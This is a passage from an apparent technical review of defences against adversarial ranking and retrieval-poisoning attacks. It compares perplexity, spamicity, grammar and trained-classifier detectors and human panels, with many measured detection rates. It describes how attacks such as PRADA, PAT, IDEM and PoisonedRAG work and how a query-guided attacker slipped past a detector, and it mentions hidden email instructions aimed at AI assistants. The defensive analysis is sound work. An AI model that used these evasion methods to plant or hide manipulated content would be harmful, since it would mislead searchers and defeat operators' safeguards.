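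Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false positives by training a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and length. In their test, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts. This worked because GCG adds a long string to a complete request, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were very short. Length is less useful for finding ranking triggers, since a short trigger hardly changes a passage's length. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary prompts.

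### Where the threshold comes from

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the filter flagged none of those requests when they appeared without a GCG string. At the same threshold, the whole-text filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from another collection, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The researchers considered this too many to discard and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

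Despite these figures, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that cites their work, describes perplexity filters as appealing for their low false-positive rate, on the grounds that legitimate inputs are rarely improbable. That may be true of most inputs, but a filter that runs on every document in a collection must also handle the rare exceptions.

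A threshold based on a percentile of a reference set is more stable than one based on the maximum, because a single very strange document can determine the maximum. If the operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of a large sample of genuine documents, the filter should flag about 1% of similar documents in future. This method requires no examples of attacks, but the sample has to resemble the texts the filter will later check.

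Researchers can limit the false-positive rate by setting the threshold on the test data itself. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks on language models that grade answers, sets the threshold for a ten-token sliding window so that the filter flags at most 5% of the genuine answers in the test set. This is a fair way to compare attacks, but it leaves out an error an operator would face, because new genuine texts may differ from the sample used to set the threshold.

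Even a low false-positive rate can affect many lists of search results. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of genuine documents, and these errors are independent, about 10% of lists with ten genuine results will lose at least one.

### A threshold that did not transfer

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured in *SCI-Defense* how much detection an operator can lose by using a threshold from other data. SCI-Defense screens product listings and web pages before an LLM ranker orders them, and moves any it flags to the bottom of the list. It combines an LLM judge that looks for persuasive writing, a check for inflated relevance, and a perplexity filter for unnatural strings.

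The perplexity filter uses the smallest version of GPT-2 and follows Jain and colleagues' windowed design. It divides the first 1,024 tokens of each text into non-overlapping ten-token windows and flags the text if any window has a perplexity above 20,000. This limit is so high that the window in the earlier example, at 735, would pass easily. A six-token trigger beside four ordinary tokens would exceed it only if the language model gave each trigger token a probability of about 1 in 2 million.

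The perplexity threshold is so high because of the texts used to set it. Yu and colleagues chose the thresholds for all three checks together, using 288 manipulated and 1,437 genuine texts, to catch as many manipulated texts as possible while flagging at most 1% of genuine ones. All the manipulated texts were fluent arguments for a product or page. The LLM judge caught most texts of this kind, so a lower perplexity threshold would have added false positives and caught few more manipulated texts.

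They then tested the filter on 1,776 published prompts from StealthRank, an attack on LLM rankers that searches for promotional text under a fluency constraint. Each prompt appeared after the description of the product it promoted. They compared these with 429 honest descriptions from the same product collection. The LLM judge flagged none of the prompts, so almost all detection depended on perplexity.

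| False-positive rate | Source of the threshold | Prompts caught | Range across the six models used to build the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | Carried over from other data | 22% | 8–40% |
| 1% | Set on the test data | about 44% | 23–63% |
| 5% | Set on the test data | about 65% | 45–87% |

(The overall figures in the last two rows are averages of the results for each model, weighted by the number of prompts.)

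The filter caught 22% despite an AUROC of 0.92 because AUROC compares the two groups in pairs, and most of those pairs include a fairly typical honest description. A threshold with a low false-positive rate has to be above the scores of almost all honest descriptions, including most of the strange ones. Product descriptions often contain model numbers and part codes, which GPT-2 predicts very poorly, so some honest windows probably score as high as gibberish.

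A simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose the logarithms of the scores follow bell curves of equal width for honest and manipulated texts. An AUROC of 0.92 then puts the two averages about 2.0 standard deviations apart. Flagging only 1% of honest texts requires a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above their average. This is also above the average for manipulated texts, and the filter would catch only 37% of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.23%, the threshold rises to 2.8 standard deviations and the filter would catch 20%. The actual results were 44% and 22%, so the model can explain the low detection rate without assuming anything unusual about the prompts.

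The carried-over threshold was higher than intended and flagged only one of 429 honest descriptions. A threshold of about 8,757, less than half as high, would have given a false-positive rate of 1% and caught about twice as many prompts. Yu and colleagues point out that an operator couldn't set a threshold on the test data. The operator could get close to this result with a separate sample of honest listings from the same catalogue, but the sample would need to be large. With 429 descriptions, a rate of 1% corresponds to about four texts, so a few unusual listings determine the threshold.

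Even with the better threshold, the filter missed more than half of the prompts. It may have missed some because a boundary split them between two windows. The filter would also miss any trigger after the first 1,024 tokens. In Yu and colleagues' main test, 457 of the 1,152 manipulated texts were long enough to reach that limit. Yu and colleagues recommend scoring long texts in overlapping segments.

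### Planted text that is easier to predict than genuine text

A better threshold can help only if manipulated texts tend to have higher perplexity than genuine ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* describes a case where they did not. Its attack, DEJA, targets the generated answer rather than the ranking, so its results are evidence here only about the filter. On the Wikipedia passages of Natural Questions, one of three question sets tested, the filter did little better than chance.

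| Question set | Genuine passages | Mean perplexity | Planted documents | Mean perplexity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 495 | 29.0 | 275 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 477 | 13.3 | 236 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 488 | 20.1 | 275 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On HotpotQA, planted documents had higher perplexity than genuine ones in 76% of pairs, although their mean was slightly lower. A few very strange genuine passages probably raised the genuine mean, as on Natural Questions. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports that any threshold low enough to catch the planted HotpotQA documents would also flag many genuine ones, but it doesn't give the rates.

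An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually scores genuine text as more suspicious than planted text. On FiQA, a random planted document had higher perplexity than a random genuine passage only 20% of the time. An operator who discarded the texts with the highest perplexity would mostly remove genuine financial advice and keep the planted documents.

The operator could reverse the rule and flag texts with unusually low perplexity, which would turn the AUROC of 0.197 into 0.803. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* argues that a reversed filter would penalise the most reliable passages. The paper doesn't measure their reliability, but the concern is plausible because many good documents use standard terms, official wording and familiar structures, or repeat definitions and well-known facts, all of which are easy for a language model to predict. The filter would also flag honest pages written with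 a language model.

The reversed rule would also fail on other collections. On HotpotQA it would have an AUROC of only 0.24, so an operator would have to know in advance whether to flag high or low perplexity for each kind of text. An attacker who learned of the rule could also easily avoid it by adding a few rarer words, since making a text less predictable is much easier than making it more predictable.

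*Beyond Explicit Refusals* attributes the planted documents' low perplexity on FiQA to the attack's optimisation, which it says made them unusually coherent and well suited to finance. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 mini wrote them. Language models tend to produce probable words, and another language model usually assigns those words a high probability too. On FiQA, the planted documents' perplexities had a standard deviation of only 1.9, compared with 13.9 for the genuine passages, which came from many different writers.

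*ADMIT* (2025), an attack on automated fact-checking, produced a similar reversal, with an AUROC of 0.23. In a test with 100 planted and 900 genuine passages per dataset, the filter flagged over 60% of the genuine passages and missed more than 80% of the planted ones. This is weaker evidence, because the description of the test specifies a tokenizer but not the language model used to compute the probabilities.

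Text less predictable than this can also get past a filter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested perplexity filtering as a way to detect emails with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. It worked extremely well on unreadable strings from a token search, but poorly on readable instructions.

### Which failures an operator can repair

Several of these failures come from the filter, not the text. Scoring in windows deals with dilution, overlapping the windows deals with triggers that cross a boundary, and scoring a long page in segments deals with triggers near its end. A new threshold helps when the old one came from a different kind of text. A mixed collection may need separate thresholds for different languages, lengths and document types, since a limit suitable for product codes would be far too lenient for encyclopedia articles.

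The operator can compare the AUROC with the detection rate at the current threshold to find out whether a new threshold could help. If the AUROC is high and the detection rate is low, a lower threshold will catch more triggers but also produce more false positives. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, moving the threshold changes the detection rate and the false-positive rate by similar amounts.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) found two kinds of failure in filters that look for planted documents among search results, including filters that don't use perplexity. Removing one cue from the planted text lowered the AUROC somewhat but made the existing threshold useless. A new threshold could restore detection if the operator accepted more false positives. Removing a second cue as well left the filters unable to separate planted documents from the rest at any threshold. Readers often can't tell from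 published results which kind of failure to expect, because 12 of the 21 evaluations the paper surveyed gave no false-positive rate for the threshold in use.

In Yu and colleagues' main test, a windowed perplexity filter caught little of the fluent text, even with a threshold chosen for this kind of data. The attacks added product arguments and invented reviews, written by a language model, to existing listings and web pages. The filter caught 2.8% of the arguments and 5.4% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.3% of genuine texts. Its AUROC was 0.664, which probably overstates how unusual the added text was. The filter scores a text by its highest-perplexity window. Because the original description remained in place, adding text could hardly lower that score, but each extra window could raise it. The manipulated texts were typically more than three times as long as the genuine ones, which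 would tend to raise their scores even if the added text were no more unusual than ordinary writing.

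## Spam scores, grammar models and trained classifiers

A trigger predictable enough to pass a perplexity filter may still repeat the query's words unusually often or contain grammatical mistakes. An operator can check for either directly, or train a classifier on examples of manipulated passages.

### Counting the query's words

The spamicity score continues the old defence against term spamming. It builds on TF-IDF, a standard way to weight a word w in a passage d:

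weight(w, d) = (number of times w occurs in d) × log(N / n_w)

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n_w the number that contain w. Suppose "gout" occurs in 8,800 of 8.8 million passages. Each mention then has a weight of log(1,000), or 6.9, while a word found in one passage in ten has a weight of only 2.3. Copying the query "what causes gout" twice into a passage about something else raises its weight for "gout" from 0 to 13.8, which is conspicuous in a short text.

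Researchers use the 2008 version, Online Spam Detection, against ranking attacks. It compares a passage with a query and gives the passage a score between 0 and 1. Liu, Kang and colleagues tested it in 2022 on 50 passages with PAT triggers and 50 with the query copied in.

| Threshold | Query stuffing caught | PAT caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 42% |
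| 0.10 | 98% | 86% |

PAT is clearly harder to catch than query stuffing at the three higher thresholds. The table gives no false-positive rates, so it doesn't show whether any of these thresholds would be practical. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, later ran the same code on thousands of manipulated passages and their originals. At a threshold of 0.16, it caught 44.7% of PAT's passages, close to the earlier result, but also flagged 28.1% of the originals. At 0.36, it flagged fewer than 1% of the originals but caught only 1.6% of PAT's passages. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 to catch 86% would therefore mean discarding well over a third of genuine text.

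### Checking the grammar

Liu, Kang and colleagues also ran these passages through Grammarly, as they did with the collisions, and through a second grammar checker, Chegg Writing.

| Text | Grammarly | Chegg Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 77 | 39 |
| With PAT triggers | 98 | 59 |
| With PAT triggers, no fluency or coherence term | 118 | 72 |
| With the query copied in | 132 | 71 |

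These figures appear to be total issues across a sample. If the sample was the same 50 passages, PAT's triggers added less than half an issue per passage, and the originals had about 1.5 each by Grammarly's count, so an operator couldn't identify a manipulated passage by its error count. Query stuffing probably scores badly because people type queries without capitals or punctuation.

An acceptability classifier gives a graded judgement instead of a count. Chen and colleagues used a RoBERTa model trained on CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which contains example sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the operator discards passages that score below a threshold. It was trained without examples of ranking attacks, so using it doesn't require knowing how the attacker works. However, it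 was trained on single example sentences written by linguists, and web passages often include headings, lists and sentences cut off at the start or end. It may well score many of these as ungrammatical.

### A benchmark with three attacks

Chen and colleagues, who had also developed IDEM, built their benchmark from MS MARCO passages manipulated by PAT, IDEM and an older attack that replaces words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed the older attack, described in *PRADA*, for an outsider who sees only the order of the search results.

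1. The attacker trains an imitation model, treating the target ranker's top results as relevant.
2. The imitation model's gradients show which words in the passage affect its score most.
3. The attack moves the vectors of these words in small steps to reduce the loss

   L = Σ max(0, 1 − s(q, d) + s(q, d′))

   where s is the imitation model's score, d the attacker's passage, and the sum runs over the competing passages d′. If the attacker's passage scores 2.5 and a competitor 3.0, that competitor adds 1.5 to the loss. It adds nothing once the attacker's passage is ahead by 1 point.
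4. For each important word, the attack picks the synonym whose vector is closest to the moved one. It keeps the replacement only if the target ranker then places the passage higher.

PRADA replaces words with synonyms rather than inserting a trigger, but a filter still has to distinguish the altered passage from genuine text. A synonym can be close in meaning but read oddly in its sentence, so the attack tends to raise perplexity.

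For each query and attack, Chen and colleagues took one passage that MiniLM had ranked between 51 and 1,000, manipulated it, and kept the new version if it ranked any higher. This gave 143,897 manipulated passages for training and 10,065 for testing, each paired with its original.

Chen and colleagues also used the pairs to train BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers that label originals 0 and manipulated versions 1. Because every manipulated passage has a counterpart on the same subject, the classifiers can't use topic to predict the label and have to rely on traces of the manipulation itself. Some of the classifiers take only the passage as input, and others also take the query.

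The next table shows the results when Chen and colleagues used examples of all three attacks to set the thresholds and train the classifier. Accuracy is the share of texts labelled correctly. Half of the texts were manipulated, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Genuine text flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 25.8% | 44.7% | 68.9% | 28.5% | 59.2% |
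| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 26.5% | 61.4% |
| Acceptability | 85.8% | 86.6% | 44.5% | 26.2% | 73.1% |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% | 98.0% |

Spamicity and perplexity miss different attacks. IDEM's sentences repeat the query, so spamicity catches most of them, but they are also fluent, so perplexity flags them barely more often than genuine text. PRADA's synonyms raise perplexity but add no query words, and spamicity flags PRADA's passages slightly less often than their originals. An operator could discard anything that either detector flags, but at these thresholds that could remove up to 55% of genuine passages.

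The acceptability classifier does best of the three detectors not trained on attacks, mainly because of its results on PRADA and PAT, both weak attacks. *Led to Mislead* (2026) tested them on passages that had ranked between 51 and 100. PRADA moved 1.2% of these into the top ten and PAT 1.4%, compared with 44.5% for CRAFT, the attack that the paper introduces. The test set was hard for all the attacks, because 125 of its 200 queries came from those on which an earlier stage of CRAFT had failed to lift any passage far enough. On IDEM, a much stronger attack than PRADA or PAT, the acceptability classifier caught fewer than half of the passages while flagging over a quarter of genuine ones.

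### Three manipulated passages in a thousand

An accuracy of 61% or 73% looks modest but useful, until manipulated passages become as rare as they are in a real search engine.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with lists of up to 1,000 candidates per query, of which at most three were manipulated. At the perplexity threshold of 44.0 that gave the best accuracy in training, the filter flagged 26.2% of genuine candidates and 49.3% of manipulated ones. For a full list it would discard

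997 × 0.262 ≈ 261 genuine passages

to catch

3 × 0.493 ≈ 1.5 manipulated ones.

Only about one in 180 discarded passages would be manipulated. Raising that share to half at the same detection rate would require cutting the false-positive rate to about 0.15%.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that discarded nothing would still classify 997 of every 1,000 candidates correctly. The threshold of 44.0 was tuned on data in which half of the texts were manipulated. That tuning gave missed attacks and lost genuine passages equal weight, as if manipulated and genuine texts were equally common.

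Chen and colleagues measured the effect on searchers with MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank within the top ten. A query scores 1 if its first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on, or 0 if the top ten contain no relevant passage. MRR@10 is the average of these scores over all queries. For three queries whose first relevant passages rank first, fourth and outside the top ten, it is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or 0.417.

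| Ranking | MRR@10 | Genuine passages flagged | Relevant passages lost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.392 | – | – |
| Attack, no filter | 0.360 | – | – |
| Spamicity filter | 0.122 | 30.3% | 0.74 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.273 | 26.2% | 0.31 |
| Acceptability filter | 0.304 | 26.4% | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 0.384 | 1.6% | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 0.345 | 0.8% | 0.13 |

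The perplexity filter hurt the ranking more than the attack did. The three manipulated passages lowered MRR@10 by 0.032, and filtering lowered it by a further 0.087. Chen and colleagues then searched for the perplexity threshold with the best MRR@10. The best was 472, where the filter caught 1.2% of manipulated passages and left the ranking unchanged. At their best thresholds, the spamicity and acceptability filters also discarded almost nothing. None of these detectors improved the ranking at any threshold.

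A RoBERTa classifier that read only the passage recovered about four fifths of the loss in MRR@10, bringing it to 0.385. Chen and colleagues got this result by raising the classifier's decision boundary from 0.5 to 0.99, so that it discarded only passages it scored as almost certainly manipulated. At that boundary it still discarded around 12 genuine passages in a full list for every three manipulated ones.

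MRR@10 doesn't count most of those losses. Discarding a genuine passage lowers the score only if that passage is labelled relevant, and most MS MARCO queries have a single labelled passage. Discarding an unlabelled passage ranked above the labelled one raises the score. At the 0.5 boundary, RoBERTa removed an average of 0.65 passages ranked above the relevant one, and 0.25 of these were genuine. Some of the genuine passages may have answered the query well.

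### Why reading the query backfires

The RoBERTa classifier that also took the query as input was the most accurate detector in the benchmark, scoring 99.4% on the balanced test. In the candidate lists, it flagged only half as many genuine passages as the version without the query. Yet filtering with it made the ranking worse than using no filter, because the genuine passages it flagged were often the relevant ones. It discarded 0.8% of genuine candidates, including an average of 0.13 relevant passages per query. With a boundary of 0.99, it reached an MRR@10 of 0.356, still below the unfiltered 0.360. BERT with the query did worse, at 0.280 with the usual boundary.

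The cause is the training data. Its genuine passages had ranked between 51 and 1,000, so most matched their queries poorly. The manipulated versions were the same passages after an attack had made them look more relevant. A classifier given the query can therefore separate the two groups by treating a close match as evidence of manipulation. This works on the balanced test, where few genuine passages match closely, but in a list of search results the closest match is often the right answer, and the classifier can wrongly flag it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a classifier should take only the passage as input. Adding relevant passages to the training data as further genuine examples might also help, but they didn't try it.

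The spamicity score has the same flaw, even though it isn't trained. Relevant passages tend to use the query's words, which the score counts as a sign of spam. It flagged 30% of genuine candidates but removed 0.74 relevant passages per query, by far the most of any detector. Perplexity and acceptability scores don't depend on the query, and they removed relevant passages at about the same rate as genuine passages overall.

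### Attacks missing from the training data

RoBERTa's 98% depends on training on examples of every attack. Chen and colleagues also trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on all three. These are the results for the version that takes only the passage as input.

| Trained on | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Genuine text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
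| PAT | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.17% | 0.2% |
| IDEM | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
| All three | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% |

A classifier trained on PRADA had learned to recognise PRADA's substitutions and labelled nearly everything else genuine. Its overall accuracy on the three attacks was still 66.1%, because it labelled almost all the genuine texts correctly. Transfer was best between IDEM and PAT, which both insert new text. BERT trained on IDEM with access to the query caught 46.1% of PAT's passages, but this kind of classifier also discards relevant results. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues also describes trained detectors as effective against known attacks and poor against unseen ones.

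The last row of the table is more encouraging. Training RoBERTa on all three attacks at once barely lowered its scores on PRADA and PAT, and lowered its score on IDEM by 2.5 percentage points. An operator could therefore run every published attack and add the results to one classifier's training data, though the classifier would still be vulnerable to unpublished attacks.

Acceptability held up much better on new attacks. With a threshold tuned only on PRADA, it reached 73.0% accuracy on all three attacks, practically the same as with a threshold tuned on all three. But it depends on attackers making grammatical mistakes, and newer language models make few. To produce training examples for CRAFT, *Led to Mislead* used Qwen3-32B to write a sentence for each passage, check the new rank, and revise the sentence up to five times. The best insertions moved 62.2% of passages ranked 51 to 100 into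 the top ten. The mean acceptability score of these passages went from 0.78 to 0.77, and for the lowest-ranked passages it stayed at 0.72. Mean perplexity rose more noticeably, from 37.3 to 42.4 for the first group and from 51.4 to 67.4 for the second. These averages don't give a detection rate, but they show very little difference in acceptability for a threshold to detect.

Chen and colleagues tested transfer only at the classifier's usual threshold of 0.5. The classifier might have scored unseen attacks slightly above genuine text but below 0.5, in which case a lower threshold would have caught some of them. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* gives examples from October 2026 where a new threshold helped and others where it did not, all from detectors of documents planted to mislead a question-answering system. One detector is a small neural network trained on features of the document and the question,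 such as the document's length and whether it contains the question word for word.

In a medical collection, the network detected all the planted documents, which were all much shorter than the genuine ones. After the researchers padded the planted documents to normal length with shuffled words from genuine text, the network missed 98.6% of them at its existing threshold, although its AUROC was still 0.953. A new threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would have reduced the misses to 32.1%.

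Resetting the threshold did not fix other detectors. PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack of this type, puts the target question in front of each planted passage, much like query stuffing. A rule that only looked for the question caught every such passage and flagged 2.5% of genuine ones. When the question was deleted, 93% of the passages still reached the retrieved results, and the rule missed 88.2% of them. RAGuard, a published filter that uses perplexity and similarity to the question, missed 19.1% of passages with the question and 76.3% without it. It still missed 79.6% of the latter when its threshold was reset to a 5% false-positive rate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that at least eight used planted passages containing the question, so their detection rates may largely measure how well a filter spots a copied question.

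Detectors therefore still fail to generalise in this neighbouring task, though less completely than in 2023. The neural network had trained only on documents planted for two other question sets, but it missed 1.5% of PoisonedRAG's original passages and 11.8% once the question was removed from them, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. It transferred to a new collection and a different writer, but the attack still followed a pattern similar to those in its training data. These tests used only 40 questions per collection, and the detectors had to classify about ten retrieved documents per question, which is far easier than screening a list of 1,000 candidates.

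An attacker who can query the detector does much better, as Song and colleagues expected of trained classifiers in 2020. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, an attacker removed the question and other telltale phrases and matched the length of genuine text. The attacker then swapped words, checking up to 500 times per document whether the detector let it through. The detector passed 97.7% of the resulting documents.

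## Whether human readers notice

Attackers can test an attack on a classifier much more easily than on people, and people may notice things that no filter measures, such as an off-topic sentence. Researchers who introduce a ranking attack therefore often ask a few people to read the manipulated texts and say whether they look normal.

### Fluent triggers in the wrong place

Liu, Kang and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests in 2022, for PAT. Three PhD students in information science, each with over three years' experience annotating text, read 50 triggers per method. They rated the fluency of each trigger on its own from 1 to 5, and also read it in front of its host passage and marked the result as normal or perceptible.

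| Trigger | Fluency of trigger alone | Kendall's tau | Trigger plus passage judged normal | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied query | 4.78 | 0.66 | 10% | 0.56 |
| Full PAT | 4.35 | 0.76 | 70% | 0.62 |
| PAT without the coherence term | 3.62 | 0.90 | 14% | 0.67 |
| PAT without the fluency term | 3.18 | 0.90 | 14% | 0.67 |
| PAT without either | 2.68 | 0.85 | 12% | 0.63 |

The copied queries had the highest fluency rating, but the students judged only 10% of the passages containing them to be normal. A search query is readable by itself, but here it preceded a passage that was usually about something else. Liu, Kang and colleagues attribute the low score to that mismatch. A rating of the trigger alone therefore doesn't predict whether readers will notice it.

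Clumsy wording also made triggers noticeable. Without the fluency term, PAT still optimized triggers to match the passage, but the students accepted only 14% of them. Removing the coherence term instead lowered acceptance just as much, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of mismatch because the triggers' fluency also fell, from 4.35 to 3.62.

Adding either constraint alone barely helped to fool the students, since the difference between 14% and 12% is one passage in 50. Each constraint also weakens the attack, so adding only one loses some ranking strength while making the passage hardly any more likely to fool readers.

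The last column gives Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, which measures how far annotators agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each labelled a random 70% of passages as normal, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of passages on average. At that rate, a kappa of 0.62 means they agreed on about 0.58 + 0.62 × 0.42 = 84%. Kendall's tau measures how similarly annotators rank the triggers by fluency, with 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was reasonable on both measures.

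With 50 passages per method, the 70% acceptance rate for full PAT has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The published ratings also don't include untouched passages, so the rate has no baseline. PAT's triggers would have gone unnoticed if the students had also accepted only 70% of untouched passages, but nearly a third of the triggers would have stood out if the students had accepted every untouched passage.

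### Rating the whole text

*Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) includes such a baseline. Its attack, RELEVANT, uses reinforcement learning to add a trigger or replace words so that a web page ranks higher for a group of queries on one topic. Three annotators read 50 manipulated pages per method along with the originals. They rated fluency from 1 to 5 and judged whether someone had attacked the text.

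| Text | Fluency | Judged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.68 | 89% |
| RELEVANT trigger | 4.21 | 82% |
| PAT trigger | 3.85 | 73% |
| RELEVANT trigger, no naturalness constraints | 2.89 | 14% |
| Trigger made of query words | 2.35 | 5% |

Here, ranking the nine kinds of text in the full results by fluency gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the share judged normal. This is probably because these annotators rated the trigger and page together, so a trigger on the wrong subject could lower the fluency score. The PhD students had rated triggers in isolation, where they couldn't see such a mismatch, so "human fluency" can mean quite different things in different papers.

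RELEVANT's naturalness constraints raised the share judged normal from 14% to 82%, while the average gain in rank fell only from 39.2 places to 36.7. On these figures, an attacker can get past most expert readers by giving up about 6% of the gain.

The pages themselves may have helped hide the triggers. One hotel page begins with leftover menu text, including "Skip to main content" and a prompt to sign in. RELEVANT put the trigger "all inclusive resort was" in front of this text, and neither is a sentence. The trigger improved the page's average rank from 98.5 to 18.3.

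### How often readers suspect genuine text

Other panels have also judged whether text was normal or manipulated. Chen and colleagues tested IDEM with 32 passages per method, and two computer science graduate students judged each passage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested AttChain with three annotators and 50 documents per method. Bigdeli and colleagues had two annotators judge passages from their attack, EMPRA, which shifts a passage's sentence vectors towards the query and turns them back into text.

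The table shows the share of texts judged normal. The last column covers copied queries and other insertions of query words.

| Attack under test | Untouched | That attack | PAT | Query words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | – | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| IDEM | 69% | 78% or 64% | 55% | 36% |
| RELEVANT | 89% | 82% | 73% | 5% |
| AttChain | 89% | 85% | 53% | 12% |
| EMPRA | 50% | 59% | 55% | 50% |

PAT's score varies from 53% to 73% across panels, and the score for untouched text from 50% to 89%. The panels read different texts and seem to have had different standards for what counts as normal, so percentages from different papers can't be compared directly. The gap between manipulated and untouched text within a single panel is more useful. For AttChain, that gap is 4 points, or two documents in 50, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

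IDEM's two scores are for the versions with up to 100 and up to 500 candidate sentences. With 100, the annotators accepted its passages more often than untouched ones, but the kappa was only 0.11, which means two annotators would agree on about 69% of passages, compared with 66% by chance. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because well-hidden manipulation is hard to agree on. But the kappa was 0.54 for the version with 500 candidates, which uses the same writing model. The difference between 78% and 64% is about nine judgements out of 64, so it may be noise.

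This panel would make a poor filter. It wrongly flagged 31% of untouched passages and caught 55% of PRADA's, 45% of PAT's and 36% of IDEM's with 500 candidates. The perplexity filter in the same group's later benchmark wrongly flagged slightly fewer genuine passages, and caught more of PRADA's, about as many of PAT's and fewer of IDEM's. The samples differ, but the readers show no clear advantage over the filter. The AttChain panel did better, catching 47% of PAT's documents and 25% of IDEM's while flagging 11% of untouched ones.

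Bigdeli and colleagues' annotators flagged half of the untouched passages, the same share of passages with copied queries, and a smaller share of those from EMPRA, IDEM, PAT and GPT-4. Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that these attacks preserve readers' confidence, but it is more likely that the question failed to measure manipulation. The annotators saw the query beside each passage, and an irrelevant passage may look wrong next to a query even if unaltered. Inserting a sentence about the query would then make the passage look more appropriate. Agreement was also low, with a kappa of 0.29 for untouched passages and 0.02 for the fluency ratings of those passages.

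*Led to Mislead*, a later paper, cites the IDEM and EMPRA papers for the claim that inserted triggers can look out of place to attentive readers. This can make the EMPRA result sound firmer than it is, because annotators in that test flagged 45% of PAT's passages and 50% of the untouched ones.

### Where people and software disagree

Perplexity and human judgment differ most clearly on copied query words. In the AttChain test, documents stuffed with query words had an average perplexity of 63.2, compared with 70.8 for PAT and 102.8 for PRADA, so a perplexity filter would usually rate them the least suspicious of the three. The annotators flagged 88% of them, but only 47% for PAT and 52% for PRADA. Grammar checking also misses the difference. In Chen and colleagues' test, Grammarly found 2.39 errors per passage with a copied query and 2.40 with a PAT trigger, but the annotators flagged 64%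 of the passages with copied queries and 45% of those with PAT triggers.

A spamicity score catches query stuffing more easily, but its results differ from human judgments of other attacks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested such a score on the AttChain test documents. At a threshold of 0.06, it flagged 28.7% of IDEM's documents and 14.9% of PAT's, while their annotators flagged 25% of IDEM's and 47% of PAT's. IDEM's repeated query words raise the score, but its sentences look ordinary to a reader. PAT's text contains fewer query words but is less well written.

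Software can also be much better than people at spotting gibberish. For the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", Wang and colleagues' relevance-only search put text beginning "aanatnat anyone canva taking" in front of a passage. Bigdeli and colleagues' annotators flagged 53% of the passages from this method, compared with 50% of untouched ones. An acceptability classifier flagged 94% of the method's passages and 22% of the untouched ones. An LLM judge in *GEO-Bench* (2026) also separated gradient-searched suffixes from original text, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. Chen and colleagues' annotators, like Bigdeli's, accepted about half of the passages from the relevance-only search. They may have been used to web text with broken words and stray symbols, or they may have read carelessly, but it isn't possible to tell which from the published figures.

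Some faults are visible only to a reader who thinks about the meaning. For the same query, IDEM inserted "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." The passage rose from rank 91 to rank 2, its perplexity fell from 19.2 to 18.4, and the acceptability classifier accepted it. A pregnant reader would probably find the sentence bizarre. The panels were asked about manipulation and fluency, so their verdicts don't show how often readers would reject a passage as false or absurd.

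### From annotators to searchers

All of these annotators knew they were looking for something. Chen and colleagues chose students who understood ranking attacks, and 192 of the 224 texts in their test were manipulated. People who expect manipulation are likely to report more of it, even in genuine text. An unsuspecting searcher would probably notice fewer triggers than the panels did, though a searcher who knows the subject might notice errors that a computer science student would miss.

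The tests also used texts of different lengths. Chen and colleagues' annotators read short passages, while the RELEVANT and AttChain tests used web documents, which are closer to what a searcher opens. But searchers usually see a title and a short extract first, and may never reach the trigger. None of these tests recorded whether people clicked on, kept reading, believed or reported a manipulated result.

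More recent studies have larger panels or different questions. Qian had ten annotators with NLP research experience evaluate 600 documents, including 150 genuine ones and 150 from SilentRetrieval. They rated fluency, coherence, factual plausibility and suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Genuine documents averaged 4.41 for coherence and SilentRetrieval's averaged 3.84, so the annotators registered a difference. A document counted as flagged only if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4, so one rated 3.9 would have passed. Qian warns that the test can reveal large differences in flag rates but can't prove the documents are indistinguishable from genuine ones.

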